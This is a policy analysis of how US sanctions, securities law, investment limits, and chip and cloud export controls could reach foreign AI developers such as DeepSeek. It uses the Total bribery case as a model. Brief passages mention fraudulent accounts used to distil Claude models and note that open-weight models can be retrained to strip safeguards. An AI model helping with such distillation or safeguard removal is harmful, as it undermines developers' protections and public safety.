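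Secondary sanctions threaten foreigners who deal with a blocked person, even if the deal has no connection to the United States. For example, a Malaysian cloud provider that rented computing power to a blocked Chinese developer could be blocked too. The threat can work on banks. In December 2023 President Biden warned foreign banks that they could lose their accounts at US banks if they handled significant business for Russia's military industry, and several large Chinese banks then cut back their payments with Russia.

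| Tool | Whom it targets | What officials must find |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for causing a violation | A foreigner whose payment or other act makes an American break sanctions | The transaction broke an existing prohibition |
| Blocking | The company itself | It meets the criteria in a statute or presidential order |
| Secondary sanctions | Foreigners who deal with a blocked company | They gave it the kind of support or business that the order names |

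Only the first of these needs a basis for US jurisdiction, such as the wire transfer in Total's case. The other two cut companies off from Americans, so the United States does not have to claim that its law governs what those companies do abroad.

### Has Washington sanctioned an AI developer?

It has blocked a small one. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, a start-up founded by the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, and four entities connected with its backer MiraclePlus. A jury had convicted Ding in January of stealing Google's AI trade secrets. (It also convicted him of economic espionage, but the judge dismissed those charges and the Justice Department is appealing.)

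The State Department found under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from "significant theft of trade secrets", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the Act requires sanctions after such a finding. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) shows that the sanctions on two MiraclePlus funds block their property, ban their bank transfers and foreign exchange dealings under US jurisdiction, limit loans from US banks and forbid significant American investment.

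The United States does not appear to have blocked any leading foreign developer. The most likely targets are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic says these three Chinese companies used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which they could use for distillation. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could sanction foreign developers that steal from American developers (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026).

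Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) compares the legal routes. Using trade secrets law is uncertain because a court might not accept that a model's answers are trade secrets. An existing order on cyberattacks might cover the fraudulent accounts. The article recommends a new emergency order under IEEPA. The order would start with limited measures, such as banning American cloud companies from providing computing power for training, and move to full blocking sanctions if the developers don't stop. Officials would ease the measures if the developers made commitments that could be verified.

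That proposal is closer to a conduct rule than chip controls are, because a developer could escape the sanctions by changing what it does. A House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would have officials identify and publicly list the companies responsible. It would allow, but not require, the president to block them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) defends that discretion because it leaves room to bargain. The article also warns that blocking could create legal problems for American companies with products built on Chinese open-weight models.

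All these routes concern theft. To sanction a developer for releasing an unsafe model, the president would probably need to declare a new emergency and define the forbidden conduct. Officials would then have to find that a particular developer had done it. A model that gives expert help with biological weapons might well justify an emergency, but failing to publish a safety framework would be a much weaker reason to declare one.

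Open-weight developers, which publish their model weights for anyone to download, could also argue that the weights are information. IEEPA does not let the president regulate trade in "information or informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020 two federal courts relied partly on this exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok.

Politics may matter more than law. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Blocking DeepSeek would be a much harsher step than listing it.

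### Which developers have US-registered shares?

The listing hook used against Total reaches few of the leading foreign developers. In late 2026 their position was as follows:

| Developer | Where its shares trade | Issuer under US law? |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | New York Stock Exchange and Hong Kong | Yes |
| Baidu | Nasdaq and Hong Kong | Yes |
| Tencent | Hong Kong | No |
| Zhipu AI, MiniMax | Hong Kong, since January 2026 | No |
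| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, ByteDance, Huawei | Private | No |
| Mistral (France) | Private | No |

Americans can buy Tencent ADRs, but this kind of ADR does not make a company an issuer. Zhipu and MiniMax went public without a US listing, so a young AI company evidently doesn't need one to raise money. Jurisdiction over issuers works better on suppliers, since TSMC and ASML both have US-registered shares.

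### What an issuer would have to reveal

Alibaba and Baidu must file annual reports with the SEC and may not mislead investors about anything material, meaning anything a reasonable investor would consider important. If either company relied on chips it might soon lose, it would probably have to describe that risk. It could also face a fraud case if it falsely told investors it had tested a model for dangerous abilities.

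The advance that Alibaba's subsidiary Apex paid to Megaspeed was at most about a third of one percent of Alibaba's annual revenue of roughly $140 billion, so Alibaba might not have to disclose it separately to investors. But the duty to keep accurate books applies to payments of any size. If an issuer bought smuggled chips and recorded them as office equipment, the SEC could bring a case much like the one it brought over Total's "business development expenses". Nothing public suggests that Alibaba misrecorded the payment.

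These duties protect investors, who may not worry about everything that endangers the public. An issuer could build a model that helps people make pathogens, spend nothing on testing it, and still comply fully with the accounting rules if it recorded that accurately. It might have to warn shareholders about lawsuits or regulation, but it would not have to make the model safer.

Congress could also require issuers to report their large training runs and safety tests in their SEC filings. A similar law has required them since 2012 to report certain dealings with Iran, even if the sums are too small to matter to investors.

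The US can make foreign companies listed on its exchanges comply with its rules even when their own government objects. China refused for years to let American inspectors examine the audits of its US-listed companies. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from US exchanges, and in 2022 China gave the inspectors access. The same threat would not affect DeepSeek, which has no shares listed in the US.

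### Limits on American investors

The United States also restricts what its own citizens and companies may invest in. Under a Treasury rule in force since January 2025, Americans may not make certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use. The ban also covers developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences. Investors must report deals involving some less powerful systems, starting at 10²³ operations.

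The rule binds the investor, so the Treasury doesn't need jurisdiction over the Chinese company. An American venture fund that breaks the rule faces penalties under IEEPA, and the Treasury can force the fund to sell its stake. In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law and gave the Treasury until March 2027 to write new regulations.

The restriction mainly covers private deals such as venture capital. Americans can generally still buy exchange-traded shares, including MiniMax's in Hong Kong. A separate Treasury list bars them from buying the traded shares of certain companies in China's defence and surveillance sectors. The Treasury added the Chinese AI company SenseTime to this list in December 2021, citing facial recognition software that could identify Uyghurs. SenseTime postponed its Hong Kong share offering and excluded American buyers, but still raised about $740 million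 by the end of the month.

Like the chip controls, the compute threshold does not take safety into account. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, so American money also matters less to it than to a start-up looking for its first investors.

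## How can foreign developers and governments escape or resist?

Foreign AI developers can do without American investors and stock exchanges fairly easily, but they would struggle to replace the best American-designed chips. Huawei will probably produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and most leading Chinese developers still train on Nvidia chips. However, large numbers of those chips have reached China despite US controls, and the US cannot use chip controls to recall a model that its developer has already published. Governments can also resist, and China has done so more successfully than Europe because American industry needs Chinese rare earths.

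### Which inputs are hard to replace?

| Input | Substitute for a Chinese developer | How hard is the switch? |
|---|---|---|
| US stock listing | Hong Kong or mainland exchanges | Easy |
| Dollar payments | Yuan payments through Chinese banks | Easy within China, harder when buying abroad |
| American cloud services | Alibaba, Huawei and independent Asian providers | Fairly easy, but many of these also rely on Nvidia chips |
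| AI chips | Huawei and smaller Chinese chipmakers | Hard, especially for training |
| Advanced memory and chipmaking machines | Stockpiles and new Chinese suppliers | Hardest |

Much of what is in the last row comes from South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan, so US control over it depends partly on allies.

### Chinese AI chips

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is much wider, because Nvidia's chips are faster. In H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total rated computing power), Huawei's output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

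Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects them to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made stacks, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even on optimistic assumptions, Huawei's output in 2030 would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. These estimates are uncertain, but Huawei would remain far behind even if its figures were doubled.

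The disadvantage also depends on the task. In a transcript leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company's 16,000 Huawei processors were worth about 4,000 of Nvidia's. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) finds that ratio reasonable for running finished models. For training, it estimates that Nvidia's newest chips are eight to ten times as fast as Huawei's, because training needs more arithmetic and all the chips have to exchange updates constantly.

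Training on Chinese chips is possible, though. The delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model on more than 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham consider this plausible and estimate that the run took about 10²⁵ operations and a little over a month. LongCat is a competent model but well behind the leaders. By June 2026 more Chinese developers were experimenting with domestic chips for the earlier stages of training, according to Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*

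### What Chinese developers train on

The best evidence comes from the models themselves. A model's training starts from random numbers, and different chips generate them in slightly different patterns. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* described a search for traces of those patterns in published model weights. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

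Six recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell, a generation of Nvidia chips that require a US licence for sale to China. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu and Tencent matched the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. LongCat had no Nvidia pattern.

This doesn't show that anyone broke the law. The method doesn't reveal where the chips were, and before November 2026 a Chinese developer could often rent them legally in another country. It also identifies the chips used to start a model, which probably but not certainly trained it too.

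Unemployment Labs estimates that each of these training runs used roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months. The new limit on remote access, 12,000,000 TPP, equals about 330 of Nvidia's B200s. If the developers rented their chips, most could now repeat their runs at a single site only through a supplier with a licence.

### Chips that are already abroad

BIS can deny a developer new chips but cannot take back chips already sold. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips China makes itself. The remaining 18 percent or so is in other countries, where Chinese customers may be able to rent it.

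Some of China's AI computing power arrived in breach of US controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million because nobody knows how much diversion goes undetected. The cases that prosecutors and journalists have described add up to nearly 300,000, but courts have not yet tested most of the allegations.

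Other estimates are similar. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024 alone. Epoch found a discrepancy in trade data that could reflect more than $3 billion of diverted chips.

How much this diversion matters depends on the purpose of the controls. If they are meant to keep China's total computing power well below America's, they are working in part, since the diverted chips were only about 3 percent of the world total. The diversion is far more serious if the controls are meant to stop a particular developer from training a dangerous model, because even 3,000 Blackwell chips, the top of the estimates above, equal only about 1 percent of the computing power that Epoch thinks was diverted.

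Developers also need less computing power each year to train a model of a given ability. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) cites research that the amount halves about every eight months. At that rate, 760 rented H100s in late 2028 could produce a model that would take about 6,000 of them today.

### Why finished models escape chip controls

A finished model, unlike a chip, is just a file. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each, so the model fits on a portable hard drive. One server with eight H200s can run it.

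Openly published weights are the hardest case for enforcement. DeepSeek, Moonshot and several other Chinese developers let anyone download their models' weights. The United States could order an American website such as Hugging Face to remove a model, but copies would remain on Chinese sites and on users' own computers. Even a developer that wanted to comply could not withdraw the model. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, which takes far less computing power than building it did.

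Years after Total paid bribes, US authorities could still take back the profits and put a monitor in the company. But if a published model turns out to help people make pathogens, a fine would not undo the release, though it might deter the next developer. A rule on open-weight models therefore has to stop dangerous models before they are published.

Chips still matter after that point, because serving millions of users or training a successor takes a great many of them. But Chinese chips can do more of the serving than of the training. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that they already run some popular open-weight models.

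### China's countermeasures

China has two sets of rules against complying with foreign sanctions. One set, the commerce ministry's blocking rules of January 2021, covers foreign laws that stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with a third country. A company must report such a restriction within 30 days. The ministry can then forbid compliance with the foreign law, and a Chinese company harmed by someone who complies anyway can sue for damages. The ministry issued no such order in the rules' first four years.

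The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 is broader. It forbids any organisation to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies or citizens, and it lets the victims sue in Chinese courts. The government can also freeze the assets of people who help make or apply such measures. A Malaysian data center that turned away a Chinese developer to comply with section 744.24 could in theory face a lawsuit, which would be a real threat if its owner had assets in China.

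China has used these powers selectively, mostly against American defence companies. Punishing every foreign company that obeys US export rules would drive away suppliers China still needs.

Its strongest countermeasure is a chokepoint of its own. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. On 9 October 2025, ten days after the US affiliates rule took effect, the commerce ministry announced export controls that closely resembled American ones:

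| Feature | US rules | China's rare-earth rules |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign products with controlled content | Covered above a set share of value, often 25 percent | Covered from 0.1 percent of value |
| Foreign products made with the country's technology | Foreign direct product rule | Same idea, for rare-earth refining and magnet-making technology |
| Subsidiaries of listed companies | Covered at 50 percent ownership | Covered at 50 percent ownership |

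Under these rules, a German company might have needed a Chinese licence to sell a motor to an American customer. China would have refused most military buyers and decided case by case on uses such as making advanced chips or developing AI with military potential.

China's main controls on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in late October, China suspended them until 10 November 2026, and the United States suspended its affiliates rule for about the same period.

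In November 2026 both governments extended parts of this truce into January 2027. China's extension also included its suspension of measures against 11 American companies on its "unreliable entity list", which restricts trade with China, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026). China did not mention the rare-earth rules in its announcements.

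France did not have this kind of leverage when US prosecutors pursued Total and Alstom. It responded mainly by changing its own law, while China got the United States to suspend a rule within weeks.

### Europe's blocking statute

The European Union adopted a blocking statute in 1996, after Congress passed sanctions on foreign companies that did business in Cuba or Iran. The statute forbids European companies from complying with the US laws listed in its annex unless the European Commission gives permission. It also lets them sue to recover losses caused by those laws.

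The EU's statute seemed to help at first. In 1998 the United States waived sanctions on Total over the South Pars gas field, a project for which Total was then paying bribes. But the EU had also threatened a case at the World Trade Organization, and that threat may have mattered more than the statute.

The EU's blocking statute faced its first major test in 2018, when President Trump restored sanctions on Iran and the EU updated the statute to cover them. Total, which had signed a new contract for Iran's South Pars gas field the year before, pulled out anyway. It had explained that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing and that Americans held over 30 percent of its shares. Losing access to American finance would have hurt Total much more than any penalty under the statute.

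Europe's highest court limited the statute further in 2021. Telekom Deutschland had cut off phone and internet services to the German branch of an Iranian bank. The court ruled that companies must obey the statute even without an order from a US official, but that a judge should not force a company to keep a customer if the resulting losses would be disproportionate. Telekom's parent company earned about half its revenue in the United States, so Telekom had a strong argument for dropping the bank. Britain, France and Germany also set up a payment channel for trade with Iran that avoided dollars, but it completed only one transaction before they closed it in 2023.

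The statute's annex mainly concerns Cuba and Iran and does not include the EAR, so the statute did not protect Bosch when BIS penalised the company over sales to Huawei. A newer EU law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023, lets the EU restrict trade and investment in response to economic pressure. This law could be a stronger threat, but only if enough member states agreed to use it.

European governments also want to depend less on American technology. Egan notes that even close US allies have called for AI computing power that America does not control. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70 percent of the European cloud market in 2025, and European providers only about 15 percent. The EU's plan to build several AI "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips, would reduce its reliance on American clouds but probably increase its purchases of American-designed chips.

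The EU also aims to produce 20 percent of the world's chips by 2030, though its auditors reported in 2025 that the Commission expected less than 12 percent. Europe's best source of leverage is probably the Dutch company ASML, whose lithography machines no other company can match. So far, though, the Dutch government has mostly tightened its export controls alongside the United States.

### The countries in the November 2026 rule

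Singapore and Malaysia have reacted cautiously to the new chip restrictions. A Singapore government spokesperson said the country does "not condone companies using their association with Singapore" to get around other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Singapore was also discussing the details with US officials.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data center operators should comply with US AI chip rules (AsiaOne, 2026, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). He had a lot of investment to protect, since Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) for data centers and cloud services in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Some of these projects depend on Chinese customers, but nearly all need American-designed chips.

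Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil face the same licence requirement and the same choice between Chinese customers and American chips. Chinese suppliers would like to offer them an alternative to American chips. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei is exploring markets in Malaysia and Egypt.

American pressure makes switching to Chinese chips risky. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without a licence. The same month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project using Ascend chips, and her ministry withdrew the statement a day later.

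Huawei also has few chips to spare. Unemployment Labs cites a press report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance. Matching that project would take about a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output.

### Does using a chokepoint speed up its replacement?

Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang has warned that export controls encourage Chinese companies to build rival chips, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Under a ban, customers who would have bought from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead. Their money pays for better chips and new factories, and their engineers help fix Huawei's software. Eventually China no longer needs American chips and can sell its own to other countries, so the United States loses its leverage over both China and those countries.

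Some Chinese developers are already turning to domestic chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expects AI chip sales of about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, after official Nvidia sales paused.

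But it is hard to tell how much of this the controls caused. China set up its state chip fund in 2014, eight years before the United States restricted AI chips. When the United States again allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20 in 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, and it has been hesitant about the more powerful H200. China evidently wants its own chip industry with or without a US ban.

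The American think tank IFP adds that Huawei is limited by production, not demand. Chinese factories can barely keep up with existing orders, in large part because of US and allied controls on chipmaking machines, so extra customers do little to raise output in the short run. A ban on selling chips probably speeds up China's efforts to replace them, but the controls on machines and memory slow those efforts down, and so far the slowing effect looks stronger.

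A country can weaken a chokepoint used against it, but this may take a very long time. For example, China cut rare earth supplies to Japan during a dispute in 2010, when Japan bought about 90 percent of its rare earths from China. Japan then paid for mines elsewhere, built up stocks and learned to use less, but more than a decade later it still bought about 60 percent from China.

Developers probably have less reason to switch to non-American chips if they can get American ones by meeting a safety condition than if they can never get them. China might still prefer its own chips, since it has seen how quickly BIS changes its conditions.

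### How much is the delay worth?

Supporters of the controls reply that replacement will take years and that the delay is valuable. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. It also estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

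China's AI models are not several years behind, even though its chips are. DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and came out little more than four months later. Chinese developers have kept close partly because they still had Nvidia chips, and partly because it costs less to follow other developers' advances than to make them first. If they lost the Nvidia chips, the gap would probably grow, but nobody knows by how much.

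The delay helps the United States stay ahead even if officials do nothing else with it, but it helps AI safety only if governments use the time to agree on standards and find ways to check compliance. One proposal is to build meters into chips to record how much computing they do. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years to get them into wide enough use. If work began now, that would take until the early 2030s, by which time China may be making many more of its own chips.

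## Which foreign developers could each form of US pressure reach?

If Congress required safety tests for the largest AI models, US officials could probably enforce the law against a Chinese developer that lists its shares in New York, and against a French one that rents chips from an American cloud company. They could do little about a privately held Chinese developer that trains on Chinese chips. Under the law as of December 2026, they could not make any of the three test a model, except perhaps as a condition of a chip licence.

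### One rule and three developers

Suppose a developer had to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations and test the model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Suppose also that American developers had to do the same. Three invented companies would be in very different positions:

- **Developer A** is Chinese. Its ADSs trade in New York, and it rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia.
- **Developer B** is Chinese and private. It uses Chinese chips, its customers pay in renminbi, and it publishes its weights.
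- **Developer C** is French and private. It rents from an American cloud company, and its customers pay in dollars.

| Developer and route | Does US law apply now? | Who has the duty? | What does it cover? | Penalty or denial | New statute needed for the hypothetical rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: listing | Yes | A | Its books and what it tells investors | Fines, repaid profits, delisting | Yes |
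| A: payments | Only if the business behind them is illegal | A and its banks | Fraud, laundering, sanctions breaches | Fines, forfeiture | Yes |
| A: chips | Yes | Suppliers of the Malaysian data center | Supplying chips for A's use without a licence | Fines for the supplier, no chips for A | Perhaps not |
| A: cloud | Yes, above 12,000,000 TPP | The data center | Giving A that much computing power without a licence | No new chips for the data center | Perhaps not |
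| B: listing | No | Nobody | Nothing | None | Yes, with a different hook |
| B: payments | No, but the president could block B | Americans, and foreigners facing secondary sanctions | Dealing with B | Frozen US assets, lost business | Perhaps not, but the president would need to declare an emergency |
| B: chips | Possibly, if Huawei made them | B and its chip supplier | Using or selling chips made without a licence | Little that works inside China | A statute would hardly help |
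| B: cloud | No | Nobody | Nothing | None | Yes, to cover American sites that host B's weights |
| C: listing | No | Nobody | Nothing | None | Yes, with a different hook |
| C: payments | Only if the business behind them is illegal | C and its banks | Fraud, laundering, sanctions breaches | Fines, forfeiture | Yes |
| C: chips | Yes, but France needs no licence | The seller | Checking who the buyer is | None for C | Perhaps not, if BIS required licences for France |
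| C: cloud | Barely | The cloud company | Handing over data when investigators have a valid order | Court sanctions for the cloud company | Yes for testing, perhaps not for reporting |

### Developer A

A's listing is the closest match to Total's, and Congress could copy either of two parts of the FCPA. The bribery provision, in the U.S. Code's *Prohibited foreign trade practices by issuers*, applies only when someone uses the mails or interstate commerce. An AI law with the same wording might miss A if it trained its model in Malaysia, paid in ringgit and released the model only in China. The accounting provisions have no such requirement, so they are the better part to copy.

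Congress would also have to say which company in the group has the duty. Chinese technology groups, including Alibaba and Baidu, usually list a Cayman Islands holding company that controls some of the Chinese businesses through contracts instead of shares. Under the FCPA's accounting provisions, an issuer that holds half or less of a business's voting power need only use its influence in good faith. A law that copied this limit might excuse A for a model that one of its contract-controlled businesses had trained. Congress could avoid this by covering every business in the issuer's consolidated accounts.

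The SEC might try to require the reports without a new statute. But its job is mainly to protect investors, and Congress passed a law in 2010 when it wanted issuers to report on minerals from the Congo region for humanitarian reasons.

A's dollar payments give the United States little extra reach. A payment for chips smuggled out of the United States could support a money-laundering charge, because the money-laundering statute lists that kind of smuggling as an underlying crime, but the statute does not list failing to test a model.

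In the chip and cloud rows, BIS might be able to apply the rule to A without Congress. A run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s at 40 percent of their top speed. That is more than 40 times the computing power a foreign data center can give Chinese customers before the licence requirement applies. Even over a whole year, A would need about 8,000 chips, more than ten times the limit. So practically any run A had to report would already need a licence if A used American chips abroad.

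Renting from an American company's data center in Malaysia would not help A. The November 2026 rule exempts American-owned buyers from the licence requirement for Malaysia, but they would still need a licence to provide that much computing power to a Chinese customer.

BIS could therefore ask about the training run when the data center or its supplier applied for a licence. It could also make approval conditional on A testing the resulting model, which seems likely to fall within BIS's existing powers.

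However, BIS says the rule is meant to make it harder for companies like A to train advanced models on American chips. If BIS refuses the licence, US officials can no longer offer the chips in return for safety tests, and A has more reason to switch to Chinese chips.

### Developer B

B has no US listing and no dollar income, but if it uses Huawei chips, BIS might still say it is violating the EAR. American officials cannot enforce the EAR in a Chinese data center. Offering American chips to B in return for safety tests also won't work if B doesn't want them.

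The hypothetical rule might not apply to B for some time. Meituan used more than 50,000 Chinese chips for a little over a month to do about 10²⁵ operations. The same cluster would need about a year to reach the rule's threshold of 10²⁶. B could cross the threshold sooner with more chips, but it could also make a dangerous model without crossing it.

Blocking B would stop Americans from dealing with it, but few do. Secondary sanctions would put more pressure on its foreign suppliers, although the important ones are Chinese.

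The United States has more power over B's weights on American websites. Congress could bar American hosting sites and cloud companies from offering a large model unless its developer had published test results. If B wanted American users, it would then have a reason to test. Copies would still be available elsewhere, and an American court might find that the ban restricted free speech.

The export control on model weights in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would not have helped, because it did not cover open weights.

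### Developer C

US officials could do almost nothing with C's dollar income, even though it looks like a strong link to the United States. No sanctions cover C, so its payments through New York are legal however dangerous its model is. BNP Paribas, by contrast, had moved money for clients in countries already under sanctions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, it was the first financial institution convicted of violating US sanctions.

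C's cloud contract would be far more useful to a prosecutor. If the machines are in Virginia, the training run takes place on American territory. That links the US to the offence much more closely than Total's New York wire, which carried less than 1 percent of the bribes. The prosecutor also would not have to show that Congress meant the reporting duty to apply abroad. The prosecutor loses this advantage if the machines are in Ireland, although Congress could still impose a duty on the American cloud company.

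Yet C faces fewer restrictions than A. The new licence requirement for data centers does not cover French customers. BIS has also long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export if they cannot download it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate C's access to the chips directly if the Senate also passed it. The House passed it by an overwhelming majority, according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access, China's overseas compute plans* (Li, 2026).

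The president might be able to impose the reporting half of the rule sooner by using emergency powers to issue an order like Biden's revoked one on cloud companies' foreign customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) used Biden's order as a case study. Testing is harder to require through such an order, because the cloud company can report how much computing C used but does not control what C does with the finished model.

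France might object that American tests would be unnecessary, since the EU already requires them for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The United States could answer by accepting test results that satisfy EU law. In Total's case, the United States accepted a French monitor who reported through a French authority.

### How the AI case differs from Total's

| Element | Total | A foreign AI developer | What could remove the difference? |
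|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | Bribery and false books | Releasing an untested model | Mostly better law |
| Defendant | A large company with American subsidiaries | A large company now, perhaps a small one later | Law now, but falling costs will make it harder |
| Hook | Its own listing and bank transfer | Often someone else's chips or data center | Law for A and C, not for B |
| Evidence | Contracts, accounts and transfers | Computing records, but little outside trace of tests | Law and new technical tools |
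| Penalty | A fine based on profits | No obvious profit to measure, and no way to recall weights | Law for the fine, nothing yet for recall |
| Home state's view | France was prosecuting too | The EU has a similar rule; China opposes US controls | Diplomacy |

**Offence.** Most people can recognise a bribe, but experts disagree about what counts as an adequate safety test, and results depend on how hard testers try to draw out a dangerous ability. The hypothetical rule only requires a test, so this objection is less serious than it would be if the law required every model to be safe.

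The FCPA already deals with a similar problem by requiring internal controls that give "reasonable assurances" without listing the controls a company must have. In its charges against Total, the U.S. Department of Justice named ten failings, including inadequate audits of payments to consultants and a compliance office without enough power. An AI law could likewise require reasonable assurance that a developer has looked for specified dangers. Prosecutors could easily charge a company that did no testing, but charging one for mediocre testing would be much harder.

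Better law could therefore remove most of the difference. But testers can also miss dangers because of limits in the technology, so a developer could comply fully and still release a dangerous model.

A company that spends enough on computing to cross the threshold is easy to identify as a defendant. A run that large would take about 70 million H100-hours, or $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Heim and colleagues similarly favour regulating large cloud customers, because this limits the burden to a small group building the most powerful systems.

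This will become less true as training requires less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years. Congress could let regulators lower the threshold, but regulators would then have to supervise more developers, including small ones with no American business.

Open weights add another difficulty, because the person who removes a model's safeguards may be anonymous. The best solution is to keep the duty on the original developer. Before publishing its model, B would have to test how dangerous it becomes once someone removes its safeguards. This standard is sensible for B, but the United States would still struggle to enforce it.

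Total was penalised for its own conduct, while chip and cloud rules make suppliers responsible for what their customers might do. A critic could reasonably call this unfair, but Heim and colleagues point out that governments do it in other industries. Airlines, for example, must check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them. A cloud company could similarly refuse a customer who lacked a test certificate. This would be fair if the company only had to check that the certificate was genuine, but much less fair if it had to judge the model itself.

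For A and C, Congress could put the main duty on the developer and use suppliers only to help enforce it. For B this would accomplish little, because its suppliers are also Chinese and Chinese chips are good enough for the job.

A cloud company can usually tell how much computing a customer used, but Heim and colleagues conclude that it cannot verify whether the customer ran a particular test unless it has access to the customer's code and data. The developer therefore holds most of the evidence of its tests.

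That was also true of much of the evidence against Total. A banker who saw a transfer to Geneva for a consulting contract might not have known it was a bribe. In the settlement with Total, the U.S. Department of Justice credited the company for producing documents from abroad and sharing the results of its internal investigation. A and C would have reason to cooperate in the same way to keep their listing or their chips.

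The law could also require an outside auditor to run the tests and sign the results. Heim and colleagues think further research might let customers prove more about their work on rented chips without revealing confidential data. Such proofs would make the reports easier to check, but they would not help with B's chips in China.

B does leave one kind of evidence that A and C might not. Anyone can download its model and test it. Investigators can also estimate the training run with a common rule of thumb:

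operations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × training tokens

DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token (a short piece of text), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A model of that size would need about 450 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. Investigators could get the number of parameters from the weights, but they would have to estimate the number of training tokens. The formula also leaves out some later training, but investigators could still use it to decide which developers to question.

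**Penalty.** Prosecutors based Total's fine on the $147 million it gained from the bribes. A developer that skips a safety test may save very little, and one that gives its model away may earn nothing from it directly. Congress could instead base fines on a share of worldwide revenue, as the EU does, or on the cost of the training run. The run in this example cost $140 million, which would give a starting point close to Total's.

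Recalling model weights is a harder problem. According to Willkie, the investigation of Total's payments began in 2006, eleven years after the first payment. The United States could still take Total's profits in 2013, but it would not be able to retrieve model weights that people had been copying for years.

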